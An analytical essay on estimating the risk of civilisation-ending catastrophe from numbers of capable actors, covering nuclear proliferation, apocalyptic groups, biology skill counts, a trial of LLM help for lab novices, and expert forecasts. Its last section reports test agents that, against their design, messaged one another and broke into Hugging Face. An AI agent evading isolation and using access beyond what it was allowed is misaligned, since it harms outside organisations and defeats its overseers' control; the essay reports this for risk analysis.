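Well-informed people once expected many more nuclear states. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960), the novelist and former government scientist C. P. Snow warned that if enough states made enough of these weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. He wrote, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He also expected China and several other states to have a stock of bombs within six years. China tested one in 1964, but the several other nuclear states he expected did not appear in that time. No bomb has since exploded in an attack or, as far as is publicly known, by accident.

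Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There were six in 1970 and seven in 1975.

Snow and Kennedy both made conditional predictions, though people often quote them as failed prophets. Snow described what would happen without an agreement to stop nuclear tests, and Kennedy said "unless we are successful" in negotiating one. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty a few months after Kennedy spoke, but it still allowed underground tests, so the condition was only partly met. Nobody can say how many nuclear states there would have been without the treaty. Snow's claim of certainty is harder to defend, since he did not estimate how likely each state was to set off a bomb.

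Pessimism returned after India's test in 1974. According to an account on the history site Bunk, the CIA thought that ten more nations had both the potential and the incentives to build a bomb. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea did. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme. Of these, 17 started one and ten acquired weapons they could deliver.

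Most of the states that considered the bomb decided against it or gave up. Snow had estimated that a dozen or more could arm themselves within about six years, so the number stayed low largely because of their choices, which treaties and alliances presumably influenced. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to limit N. But a nuclear programme needs a large industry that other governments can watch for, and it has little support among civilians. Sotos worries about biotechnology because it needs no heavy industry and has enormous public support.

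### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 "remain the only atomic bombs ever used in war", the Council on Foreign Relations notes in its history of proliferation. The decades without another use put an upper limit on P, at least for nuclear states.

The ten states that have had the weapon have held it for a combined total of about 530 state-years. If each state has the same probability P of making a nuclear attack in any year, independently of the others, the chance of no attack in n state-years is (1 − P)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for P gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If P were above 3/n, the chance of no attack in n state-years would be less than 5 per cent.

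For 530 state-years, the limit is about 0.57 per cent a year, or one in 175, which is low enough to reject the most alarming forecasts. A 95 per cent chance of at least one explosion among ten states in ten years would require a P of about 3 per cent a year for each state. At that rate, the chance of no explosion in 530 state-years would be roughly one in ten million.

But the limit is still high. If nine states each had a P of 0.57 per cent, the chance of a nuclear attack would be about 5 per cent each year and about 40 per cent each decade. Starting the count just after the only two nuclear attacks also lowers the limit. If the war of 1945 counts as one use, the limit rises to about 0.9 per cent.

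The United States carried out the only nuclear attacks in history within weeks of its first test, when no other state had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A single case proves little, but this one fits the view that P can depend on N, and it fits poorly with a model in which every actor has the same P whoever else is armed.

A nuclear attack might not end civilisation, so Sotos's two states need a separate calculation. Counting both from 1949 gives 154 state-years and an upper limit on P of just under 2 per cent a year for each state. If P were that high, civilisation's median lifetime would be about 18 years. A P of about 0.45 per cent for each state would have given civilisation an even chance of reaching 2026. Neither country could have ended civilisation with the few bombs it had in 1949, so the true limit is somewhat higher than 2 per cent. Counting from 1960 raises it to about 2.3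 per cent.

Whether the two states' risks are independent matters less here than one might expect. If the danger comes entirely from wars between them, it makes sense to count calendar years instead of state-years. There have been 77 calendar years since 1949, which gives an upper bound of about 3.9 per cent a year on the combined hazard. Two independent actors with a P of just under 2 per cent each would have the same combined hazard.

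Tighter limits require more assumptions. If the two superpowers are no more reckless than the other eight states, and one nuclear attack in ten would end civilisation, the limit falls to a tenth of 0.57 per cent and the median lifetime is at least about 600 years. Most of the improvement comes from the one-in-ten guess, which has no more evidence behind it than P.

Waiting longer improves the limit very slowly. Sotos calculated that a median lifetime of 1,000 years with two actors requires a P of no more than about one in 2,900. The two states would have to keep the peace for more than 4,000 years to show by the rule of three that P was that low.

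Another way to count is to treat each leader as a separate actor. About two dozen people have led the United States or the Soviet Union and Russia since their states acquired the bomb. The American president can order a strike without anyone's consent (FJehn, 2026, *Who shapes global risk?*), so a leader's character could matter a great deal. If each leader brings an independent chance of catastrophe, two dozen leaders without a catastrophe rule out only a chance above about 12 per cent per leader. Counting by leader is better if P is mainly a personal trait, because thirty quiet years under one cautious leader reveal little about the next.

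All these calculations also average over conditions that have changed. SIPRI reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and that communication between some nuclear states is poor. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in a year. An average P since 1949 could easily be too low for 2026, or too high if the worst years were in the early Cold War.

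The same method yields almost nothing for biologists. By Sotos's count, roughly 180,000 scientists had published at least five articles on genetic techniques. If all of them had been able to end civilisation since 2008, each with a P of one in a million, civilisation would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of reaching 2026. Either P is lower than that or, more likely, most of them cannot do it. Sotos himself thinks that far fewer people actually engineer organisms than publish. Eighteen years without a man-made plague that ends civilisation limit only the product of N and P, to about 17 per cent a year, so we cannot tell from them whether there are a few dangerous people or a great many careful ones.

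### Why survivors underestimate the danger

People can look back over their civilisation's history only if it has survived, so they will count zero catastrophes that ended it, whether the danger was small or enormous.

If 1,000 civilisations each faced a 4 per cent annual risk of destruction and another 1,000 faced an annual risk of one in 10,000, about 43 of the first group and 992 of the second would survive for 77 years. Historians in all 1,035 survivors would find no such catastrophe in their own past. If they estimated the annual risk by dividing catastrophes by years, they would all get zero, which would be badly wrong for the 43.

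People disagree about how much survivors should be reassured by having survived. One view is that their survival is no evidence, because they could not have observed anything else, so they should still think their civilisation is as likely to be dangerous as safe. The other is that their survival is evidence that their civilisation is safe, because survival is much more likely in a safe one. The second view seems more reasonable in this example, because about 96 per cent of the survivors live in safe civilisations. But that figure depends on knowing that the two kinds were equally common at the start. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for Earth, so the rule of three may give a false sense of precision.

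The bias is much weaker for smaller disasters. If somebody had destroyed one city with a nuclear weapon in 1975, nearly everyone else would probably have lived to record it. The absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 is therefore better evidence than the absence of a civilisation-ending war. It is misleading only to the extent that one attack would usually have led to a general war.

Near-accidents can help estimate the risk because survivors remember them. Torres writes that instrument failures and misread data have brought civilisation extremely close to nuclear war. If there were five such incidents in 77 years and each had a one-in-ten chance of ending civilisation, the hazard from accidents alone would be about 0.65 per cent a year. Civilisation would have had a 59 per cent chance of surviving all five, so our survival is consistent with those figures. If each incident had only a one-in-100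 chance, the hazard would be a tenth as large.

The conclusion therefore depends on how close the near-accidents came to disaster. They can be cited as proof that the safeguards worked, or as evidence that one tired officer might have made the difference. To judge this, we need to know how many more things would have had to go wrong, and whether those things could have gone wrong for the same reason.

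Survivors also count too few close calls, especially of the kinds most likely to be fatal, which are the most important to count. If dangerous false alarms happen once a decade and half of them end civilisation, survivors will remember, on average, only one every 20 years. If one in ten is fatal, they will remember nine-tenths of the true number, and the bias hardly matters.

### Whether a new nuclear state brings more conflict

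Nine states have acquired nuclear weapons since the United States did, and none of them has used one in war. Nine cases are very few for judging whether new nuclear states are dangerous. Even if each had about a 28 per cent chance of eventually using the weapon, there would still be about a one in 20 chance that none of the nine would use it.

Researchers have therefore looked at more common events, such as military clashes. Robison and co-authors compared many countries' nuclear weapons programmes with the outbreak of militarised conflicts. They found that the closer a state comes to getting the bomb, the more likely others are to attack it, especially over territory. Once it has the bomb, the risk drops sharply. They attribute the earlier rise to rivals who expect to lose their bargaining advantage when the programme succeeds, which gives them a reason to settle the quarrel by force beforehand.

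If they are right, the danger from a new nuclear state begins before the state counts as an actor. Risk rises with N in Sotos's model, but much of the added conflict here comes before N increases. An official who assessed only finished arsenals would miss it.

The threat of attack may cause the programme rather than result from it, since states that expect an attack have a strong reason to seek nuclear weapons. The study also measures how often others attack the newcomer, not how often the newcomer attacks them or mishandles a weapon. Only 17 countries have started programmes, so a few unusual ones can skew the statistics.

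Preliminary statistical evidence also suggests that merely being able to build a bomb makes a state a less likely target in militarised disputes. Japan is one such state, as it could assemble an arsenal relatively quickly in a crisis. This seems to conflict with the finding that approaching the bomb invites attack. Both could be true if rivals tolerate an unused capacity but feel threatened by an active programme. The findings could also differ because studies measure how close a state is to a bomb in different ways.

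Neither finding settles the dispute about deterrence. Clashes are also an uncertain guide to nuclear war, because small clashes might become more frequent while large wars become rarer. In May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles. SIPRI reports that both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. Either side of the dispute can cite this episode, as a conflict between nuclear states or as an example of restraint.

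States have shown less restraint with biological weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, list 11 states that ran offensive programmes in the last century and 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000. In one case, an outbreak killed an estimated 30,000 people in China after Japanese attacks. Most of the 18 cases happened before the treaty that banned such weapons, and there is no evidence that any state tried to build one that could threaten the existence of humanity, including its own people.

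### Who would want to end civilisation

Torres divides those who might destroy the world into agents of error, who would do it by accident, and agents of terror, who would do it on purpose. The second group excludes most terrorists and governments, because their goals require people to survive.

Among humans, that leaves four main types. Apocalyptic terrorists believe the world must be destroyed to be saved. Some radical environmentalists think the biosphere would be better off without people. Strict negative utilitarians might want to end all suffering. Idiosyncratic agents, such as some school shooters, want to kill as many people as possible before they die. FJehn gives the example of Eric Harris, one of the killers at Columbine High School in 1999, who wrote in his diaries that he wanted to kill mankind. Torres's proposed test for all four types is whether the person would press a button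 that instantly killed every human being.

Bostrom calls a similar group the "apocalyptic residual". It consists of actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so seriously harmed them, so threats of punishment or retaliation do little to deter them. The group includes people who would accept the destruction of civilisation in pursuit of another goal, as well as those who want it for its own sake.

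Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, asked whether people who want to exterminate humanity could succeed. They judged it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people want this, because human beliefs and mental states vary so much. But an individual would find it much harder to succeed than a group would, and a group needs a shared belief. Few belief systems can persuade several people to work together towards everyone's death, including their own.

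Their main candidates, which resemble Torres's, are cults and extreme religious movements, radical environmentalism, and negative utilitarianism. They know of no violent group that has explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near or medium term, although it is theoretically possible.

Kallenborn and Ackerman also describe how terrorists who could not end civilisation themselves might still add to the risk. They might sabotage an effort to prevent a catastrophe, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, or cause so much disruption that governments neglect other dangers. Modest abilities might be enough, but only if the attack came when civilisation was already in serious danger. Sotos's model does not count these people towards N or include them in any other way, although they could make someone else's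 attempt to end civilisation more likely to succeed.

### The groups that sought mass death

Very few groups are known to have made real plans to end civilisation. R.I.S.E. was a handful of young people in Chicago who wanted to protect nature by killing most of humanity and then repopulating the Earth themselves. Police arrested its two student founders in 1972, before the group had hurt anyone.

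Aum Shinrikyo was a large and rich Japanese sect, with about 10,000 followers in Japan by the mid-1990s. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, saw himself as a new Christ who would emerge from a coming apocalypse. The sect turned to violence after it failed to win seats in parliament. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a device for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

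Researchers disagree about what Aum wanted. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it sought biological weapons expressly to cause extinction, while Kallenborn and Ackerman write that it hoped to set off an apocalyptic war. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the attack, some of them in prison. FJehn reports his conclusion that members expected outside powers to bring about a nuclear apocalypse, and hoped to survive it, rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. Members may not have known everything their leader intended, and those in prison had reasons to play down their aims. But if Juergensmeyer is right, Aum did not want to kill everyone, although it is the most famous example of a group said to have wanted this.

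The members of R.I.S.E. also planned to survive. Both groups might count as willing to cause a collapse, but neither clearly wanted extinction. The Gaia Liberation Front did call for human extinction in its manifesto, though it is known for its writing and not for any attack. The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, an American militia, hoped to bring about the Second Coming through a race war and achieved none of its aims. In 2025 a follower of efilism, which holds that life should not continue because it involves suffering, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs with conventional explosives.

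Ordinary biological crime has also killed very few people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a review of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, many of which were hoaxes or threats. The only incident that killed anyone was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, which killed five people.

These failures are reassuring about the attackers' capability, but they are not evidence that P is low among people who do have the means. R.I.S.E. and Aum never had a weapon that could end civilisation, so they would have added nothing to N. We do not know what their members would have done with such a weapon.

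### Rare motives and rare skills

A very rare motive can still matter if enough people have the means. Suppose that one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, and that such people are as likely as anyone else to acquire the means. The chance that at least one capable person belongs to it is then 0.3 per cent if 3,000 people are capable, about 16 per cent if 180,000 are, and 95 per cent if three million are. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote the astronomer Martin Rees, who imagined "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine" and concluded that one irrational act or mistake could kill everyone.

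The residual can also account for much of the average P. If everyone has a one-in-a-million chance a year of ending civilisation by mistake, and one person in 100,000 also has a 10 per cent chance a year of doing it deliberately, those few people double the average. A survey of ordinary scientists' intentions would almost certainly miss them.

Sceptics doubt that one person is likely to have both the motive and the means. Becoming a skilled scientist takes years of cooperation with colleagues who may notice strange behaviour, and people in acute despair often cannot sustain a long project. FJehn adds that governments have invested heavily in stopping terrorists from getting the necessary weapons. Kallenborn and Ackerman looked for a group with both the will and the ability to attack all of humanity directly and found none. Sotos replies that highly intelligent people can still be malevolent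 or mentally ill. He is right, but this shows only that the combination is possible.

The scholar Justin Meggitt has warned against another error, which is counting groups as apocalyptic because of how they talk. According to FJehn, groups can use such language to recruit members or keep them during hard times, and some, such as the Islamic State, use more or less of it as their fortunes change. Counting everyone who predicts the end of the world would greatly exaggerate the residual.

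Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 model of biological risk shows why skill matters so much. FJehn describes it as a chain of steps, from having the idea to carrying it out worldwide without getting caught. An attacker must complete them all, and each is harder for people with few resources. If there are five steps, a powerful organisation with an 80 per cent chance at each would complete the chain about a third of the time, while a lone attacker with a 10 per cent chance at each would complete it once in 100,000 attempts. It would take about 33,000 such attackers, each trying once, to match the expected number of successes from one attempt by the organisation.

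Because the chances at each step multiply, this reassurance depends heavily on how hard the steps are. If better tools raised a lone attacker's chance of success at each step from 10 to 30 per cent without helping the organisation, only about 135 attackers would be needed to match the organisation's risk. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that a few powerful actors currently pose more risk than many weak ones, but accept that this could change if the steps become much easier.

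For now, politics may be the most likely way for someone who wants to cause terrible harm to gain the means to do it. In a 2020 report that FJehn discusses, Althaus and Baumann argued that much of the worst harm in history came from malevolent people, such as Hitler and Stalin, who gained control of institutions. Such a leader needs no scientific training, because the state already employs people who have it. Stalin controlled nuclear weapons from 1949 until his death in 1953 and did not use them, though his arsenal was small and the United States could have retaliated. Althaus and Baumann want ways to detect malevolent traits and keep people who have them out of power. Some high-security laboratories already screen their staff for such traits, but no nuclear state is known to require this screening for the person who can order a launch.

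## Trials and forecasts of how many people could gain the capability

N is as hard to estimate as P, and existing counts range from two to more than a million. Researchers have therefore studied N indirectly, by counting people who have part of what an attack would need, testing whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory, or asking experts how likely a man-made epidemic is.

### Counting scientists and fortunes

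For his 2019 paper, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for articles from 2008 to 2015 indexed under "genetic techniques". Removing letters, news items and similar pieces left 585,004 publications, which listed about 1.56 million different author names. Of those names, 179,765 appeared on at least five publications. He calls that figure a maximum, because some people publish under more than one name. Shared names also complicate the count, since several occasional authors called Wang can look like one prolific author.

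Knowledge may not be enough if an attack also needs staff and expensive equipment, so in his 2021 essay Sotos also counted who could afford one. About two dozen people and families could spend 50 billion dollars, 228 could spend 10 billion, and 2,755 could spend one billion. He doesn't know how much an attack would require. He supports the lowest figure by citing a molecular geneticist he knew, who thought in 2014 that a billion dollars would enable someone with his training to kill 95 per cent of humankind.

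| Who counts as an actor | N | Median lifetime | Median lifetime lost to one more actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of the United States and Russia | 2 | 347,000 years | 116,000 years |
| People and families with $50 billion | about 24 | 29,000 years | 1,200 years |
| People and families with $10 billion | 228 | 3,040 years | 13 years |
| People and families with $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years | 33 days |
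| Authors of five or more articles | 179,765 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes |
| Authors of at least one article | 1,555,661 | 5 months | 9 seconds |

*Own arithmetic, with P at one in a million a year. Sotos gives the medians for 2,755 actors and for 180,000.*

Depending on the proxy, one more actor therefore shortens civilisation's estimated lifespan by thirteen years or by eleven minutes. Sotos's claim that a superintelligence might hardly matter looks sound if every experienced author counts as a capable actor, but much weaker if an attack costs 10 billion dollars.

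Neither proxy measures N as Sotos defines it, because N counts only actors with the "full stack" of weapon and delivery. Someone with five papers may be the statistician who analysed the results, or may know one technique well but not the rest. A billionaire would have to hire experts, any of whom might refuse or call the police. When Sotos published the count of 180,000 authors, he put N itself at about two. He thought a few innovations could quickly raise it to 10,000. By 2021 he believed many people could already engineer harmful microbes capable of pandemic spread, although causing a pandemic is easier than ending civilisation.

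Whether AI can raise the number of capable actors depends on which resource is scarce. An AI tutor that teaches laboratory skills to a million students might add thousands of actors if money is easy to find and skill is rare. But if an attack costs a billion dollars, the same tutor adds none unless it also makes the attack cheaper.

### A bomb on paper

An experiment with nuclear weapons design shows how far knowledge can be from the full capability. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had never worked on weapons to design a nuclear bomb using only published information. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because it wanted to know what the next country to seek the bomb could achieve with a few capable people. Three physicists took part in all, and when they needed a test, they described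 it on paper and the laboratory's staff worked out what would have happened. By 1967 the physicists had a design that the laboratory's experts judged credible.

The experiment showed that secrecy about design was a weak barrier against trained physicists with enough time. It didn't test whether they could have obtained the nuclear material, built the device or delivered it, and staff supplied test results that a real team would have had to produce itself. It also had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether most young physicists would have done as well or Livermore had picked unusually good ones.

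Thousands of physicists have had comparable training since then, but only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons and no private group has. An estimate of N made in 1967 by counting the people able to design a bomb would have been too high by a factor of thousands. A count of biologists could also be too high, though perhaps by less, because biotechnology needs no heavy industry.

### Beginners in a laboratory

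*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a better-controlled test in biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory near Boston. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

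Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and were told the goal of each task, but were given no instructions for reaching it. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was success in all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent) managed it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. But the AI group did better on four of the five single tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, and did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

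The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial help, but a fivefold gain is unlikely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

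The trial was designed for expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished that a trial of its size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. People who used AI heavily did no better at growing cells than people who used it little. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped. AI often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences, and a beginner would struggle to notice. An expert might have caught the mistakes and gained more from the same model.

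The trial overstates N in some ways and understates it in others. It supplied the building, equipment and materials, and it let people do the tasks separately, so those who finished were still far from being able to do everything the capability requires. But it lasted only eight weeks, and the models it used are now more than a year old. No repeat with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October 2026.

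If the whole uplift carried over to N, which is a generous assumption, a 1.4-fold rise in a world of 3,000 actors would shorten the median lifetime from 231 years to about 163. At the ends of the interval, the median would be 312 years or 88 years. The most careful trial so far therefore leaves open whether AI of that generation would have lengthened civilisation's life or cut it by more than half.

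### What forecasters expected of the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before it was known. The median forecast was that 12 per cent would succeed without AI and 27 per cent with it. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent. The 30 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, came closest at 8 and 16 per cent, but even they expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain, but the virologists may have overestimated success because people who know a craft well can forget how hard it was to learn.

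The same people also estimated the chance that humans would cause, on purpose or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold spread. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 who replied again lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 per cent.

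Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters how they would estimate the risk if a later trial had a different outcome. The median forecast was 0.3 per cent a year if 5 per cent of the AI group succeeded, 0.7 per cent if 25 per cent did, and 1.3 per cent if 50 per cent did. A rise in beginners' success from 5 to 25 per cent therefore only about doubled the forecast risk, whereas in Sotos's model five times as many actors with the same P would mean five times the hazard.

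The forecasts make sense if beginners cause only part of the danger. A straight line through the first two points starts at 0.2 per cent when no beginner succeeds, and predicts 1.2 per cent when half do, close to the 1.3 the forecasters gave. On that reading, about two-thirds of today's risk comes from sources that wouldn't change if beginners became more skilled, such as states, experts and laboratory accidents. (Medians of different answers need not fit together so neatly, so this is only a rough interpretation.)

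The forecasters expected an AI group to have a success rate of 7 per cent if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These changes are small given how quickly AI has advanced.

### From a trial result to a yearly risk

To turn success in a laboratory into a yearly risk, somebody has to estimate everything else that an attack requires. GovAI's model of lone attackers does this by multiplying six quantities:

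- the number of people with a given education and enough money to try
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory
- the share of those who could also overcome the obstacles outside a trial, including the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it does

The table gives the main estimates, which differ by education, for today and for GovAI's scenario with AI. In that scenario, an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates can make an influenza-like virus and plan an attack.

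| Group | People | Could make the virus | Would try, per million a year | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, then 40% | 0.3, then 0.3 | 74%, then 21% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, then 11% | 0.03, then 0.06 | 19%, then 60% |
| Other people | 200 million | 0.1%, then 1% | 0.01, then 0.02 | 6%, then 18% |

*Estimates from GovAI. The shares of risk are own arithmetic from its central values.*

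GovAI estimates that about two-thirds of the biologists, and between a quarter and a third of everyone else, would overcome the outside obstacles. Its tables label these figures as the share caught or stopped, but its totals fit much better if they are the share who succeed. It gives an attempt that gets past these obstacles a 20 per cent chance of becoming an epidemic, which would kill about 2.5 million people on average.

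In the scenario with AI, the number of people able to make a virus rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, because the newcomers are less inclined to try than the biologists. Part of that rise comes from a separate assumption that graduates and others would try twice as often once they knew AI could help them. Without that assumption, the central values would give a chance of about 0.7 per cent.

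A little help from AI may not change how many people could succeed. GovAI estimates that about half of the remaining would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles, so only about 8 per cent of those willing to work for one month would work for twelve. In the model, most of the graduates who could succeed today are among these unusually persistent people. To raise the numbers much, AI would have to make success possible for people who give up after three to six months.

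The trial by Hong and colleagues found no sign that mid-2025 models had passed this threshold. By a standard calculation, its result is compatible with anything from a 10-point fall in the success rate to a 7-point rise. GovAI's condition is a 10-point rise over three months on a harder, uninterrupted procedure. A newer model might meet that condition.

GovAI's estimates are very uncertain. Its 90 per cent range for the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent today, and 0.15 to 13 per cent with AI. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates and gave medians of 0.1 and 0.6 per cent. For some quantities, the reviewers' ranges didn't overlap. They had read a draft with GovAI's figures before giving their own, which probably pulled their answers towards GovAI's.

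If 89,000 capable people produce a 0.15 per cent chance of an epidemic a year, as GovAI estimates, each has a P of about 17 in a billion. That is some 60 times lower than the one in a million that Sotos chose and thought was probably too low. His P includes accidents, which GovAI's excludes, and this may explain part of the difference. But his P is also for a far worse event, which should make it lower than GovAI's. If the biologists are that much less dangerous than he supposed, a dangerous machine adds to a much smaller existing risk and so accounts for more of the total.

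### Expert forecasts and the effect of safeguards

The broadest survey of expert opinion is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of humans causing an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3 per cent.

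The experts then reconsidered their estimates under various assumptions about AI. The median rose to 1.5 per cent if a model could match the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants didn't expect a model to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, according to the institute's own work with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore already put the risk at 1.5 per cent.

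There are reasons not to take the forecasts literally. Several models in the Boston trial, including o3, did well on tests of this kind, yet beginners who had them were no more likely to finish the core tasks than beginners without them. Forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a test and overestimated how much people could do with AI in a laboratory. Correcting only the first mistake would raise the estimate of N too far.

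The experts' answers also seem inconsistent. They put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 1.5 per cent if AI matched virologists on a test. The ability itself should be far more alarming than a test result that only suggests it. Perhaps the experts took the test result as a sign of many other abilities, or perhaps nobody can make such fine distinctions about events this rare.

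In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, the median forecast fell from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent with two kinds of safeguard in place, which removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. AI developers would have to keep their models proprietary and prevent users from jailbreaking them, and companies that sell synthetic genetic material would be legally required to screen their customers and orders. Screening also works against people who never used AI, but the forecast assumes that all the measures are adopted.

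The three estimates of a few tenths of a per cent are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Luca Righetti wrote GovAI's report, was a senior author of the Boston trial, and helped run the expert survey (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). GovAI's model takes some of its inputs from that survey, and the institute recommended the superforecasters who reviewed the model. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and Righetti's model lays out every assumption for others to criticise.

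### From an epidemic to the end of civilisation

None of these forecasts is about existential catastrophe. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would kill about one person in 80,000. GovAI's average is higher, at 2.5 million deaths, but Sotos counts four million deaths in the first 18 months of covid-19, which he says was no "end-times plague". The 981,000 people in GovAI's scenario therefore shouldn't be counted as actors who can end civilisation. They could make a known virus, and humanity has lived through influenza pandemics.

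Nobody knows what fraction of such epidemics would end civilisation, so we have to assume one to connect the two outcomes. If it is one in 1,000, the 0.9 percentage points that AI adds to the yearly chance of an epidemic raise the hazard rate by nine in a million, as much as nine of Sotos's biologists would. If it is one in ten, AI adds as much as 900 biologists. AI that helps beginners adds more risk than one ordinary extra actor if more than about one epidemic in 9,000 would end civilisation. Even if every epidemic did, it would add less risk than Sotos's murderous superintelligence, which has a P of 5 per cent a year.

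The fraction may also be lower for people AI helps than for experts, because a beginner following instructions is likely to copy something known. GovAI also considered a scenario in which AI helps to find more dangerous viruses as well. The number of people able to make one stays at 981,000, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. A count of people able to cause an epidemic would not show this change, even though this change is the one most likely to turn some of them into actors in Sotos's sense.

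### Many new actors compared with one

Comparing AI that equips people with AI that acts for itself doesn't require an exact N. If AI multiplies the number of actors by a given factor, and the newcomers have the same P as the others, it shortens the median lifetime by the same proportion whatever N was before. One more ordinary actor shortens it by only one part in N + 1. So AI that raises N by 1 per cent does more harm than one extra actor whenever there are already more than 100 actors, and the gap widens as N grows. Large counts such as the 180,000 authors make a lone superintelligence look less important and software that helps people look more important.

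With 3,000 actors, software that doubled their number would shorten civilisation's median lifespan by about 115 years, compared with 28 days for one additional actor. Sotos likewise concluded that software that greatly increased the number of people able to make civilisation-ending plagues would "likely qualify as the most dangerous software development on earth".

If AI instead added a fixed number of people, such as 3,000, to 180,000 existing actors, the median would fall by only about 23 days, less than if one person joined a group of 3,000. The spread of biological skill would look unimportant by the same measure Sotos used to call superintelligence unimportant. But the yearly hazard would rise by 0.3 percentage points.

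## AI developers and AI systems as added actors

During 2026, several AI developers reported that models under test had got into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests. None of these events was existential. In the best-documented case, AI systems spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company said they reached no customer content except five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

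Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. These events are evidence about one step, the failure of containment. Nobody has shown that any of the systems involved could end civilisation, so none adds to N. But the events are relevant to two of Sotos's assumptions, that a machine would count as one actor and that actors fail independently.

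### What counts as one

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a cybersecurity test that launched tens of thousands of agents, each a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the research organisation METR (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

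The number of actors in that test depends on what is counted. One company ran it, at least two models took part, and the agents that attacked formed one connected group of about 700. The number of agents could soon be much larger. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated that the computing hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models.

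The table shows how long civilisation would last if these units were the only actors and each had the P that Sotos used for biologists, one in a million a year.

| What counts as one actor | N | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| The company, or the connected group | 1 | 693,000 years |
| Each model | at least 2 | 347,000 years or less |
| Each agent in the attack | about 700 | 990 years |
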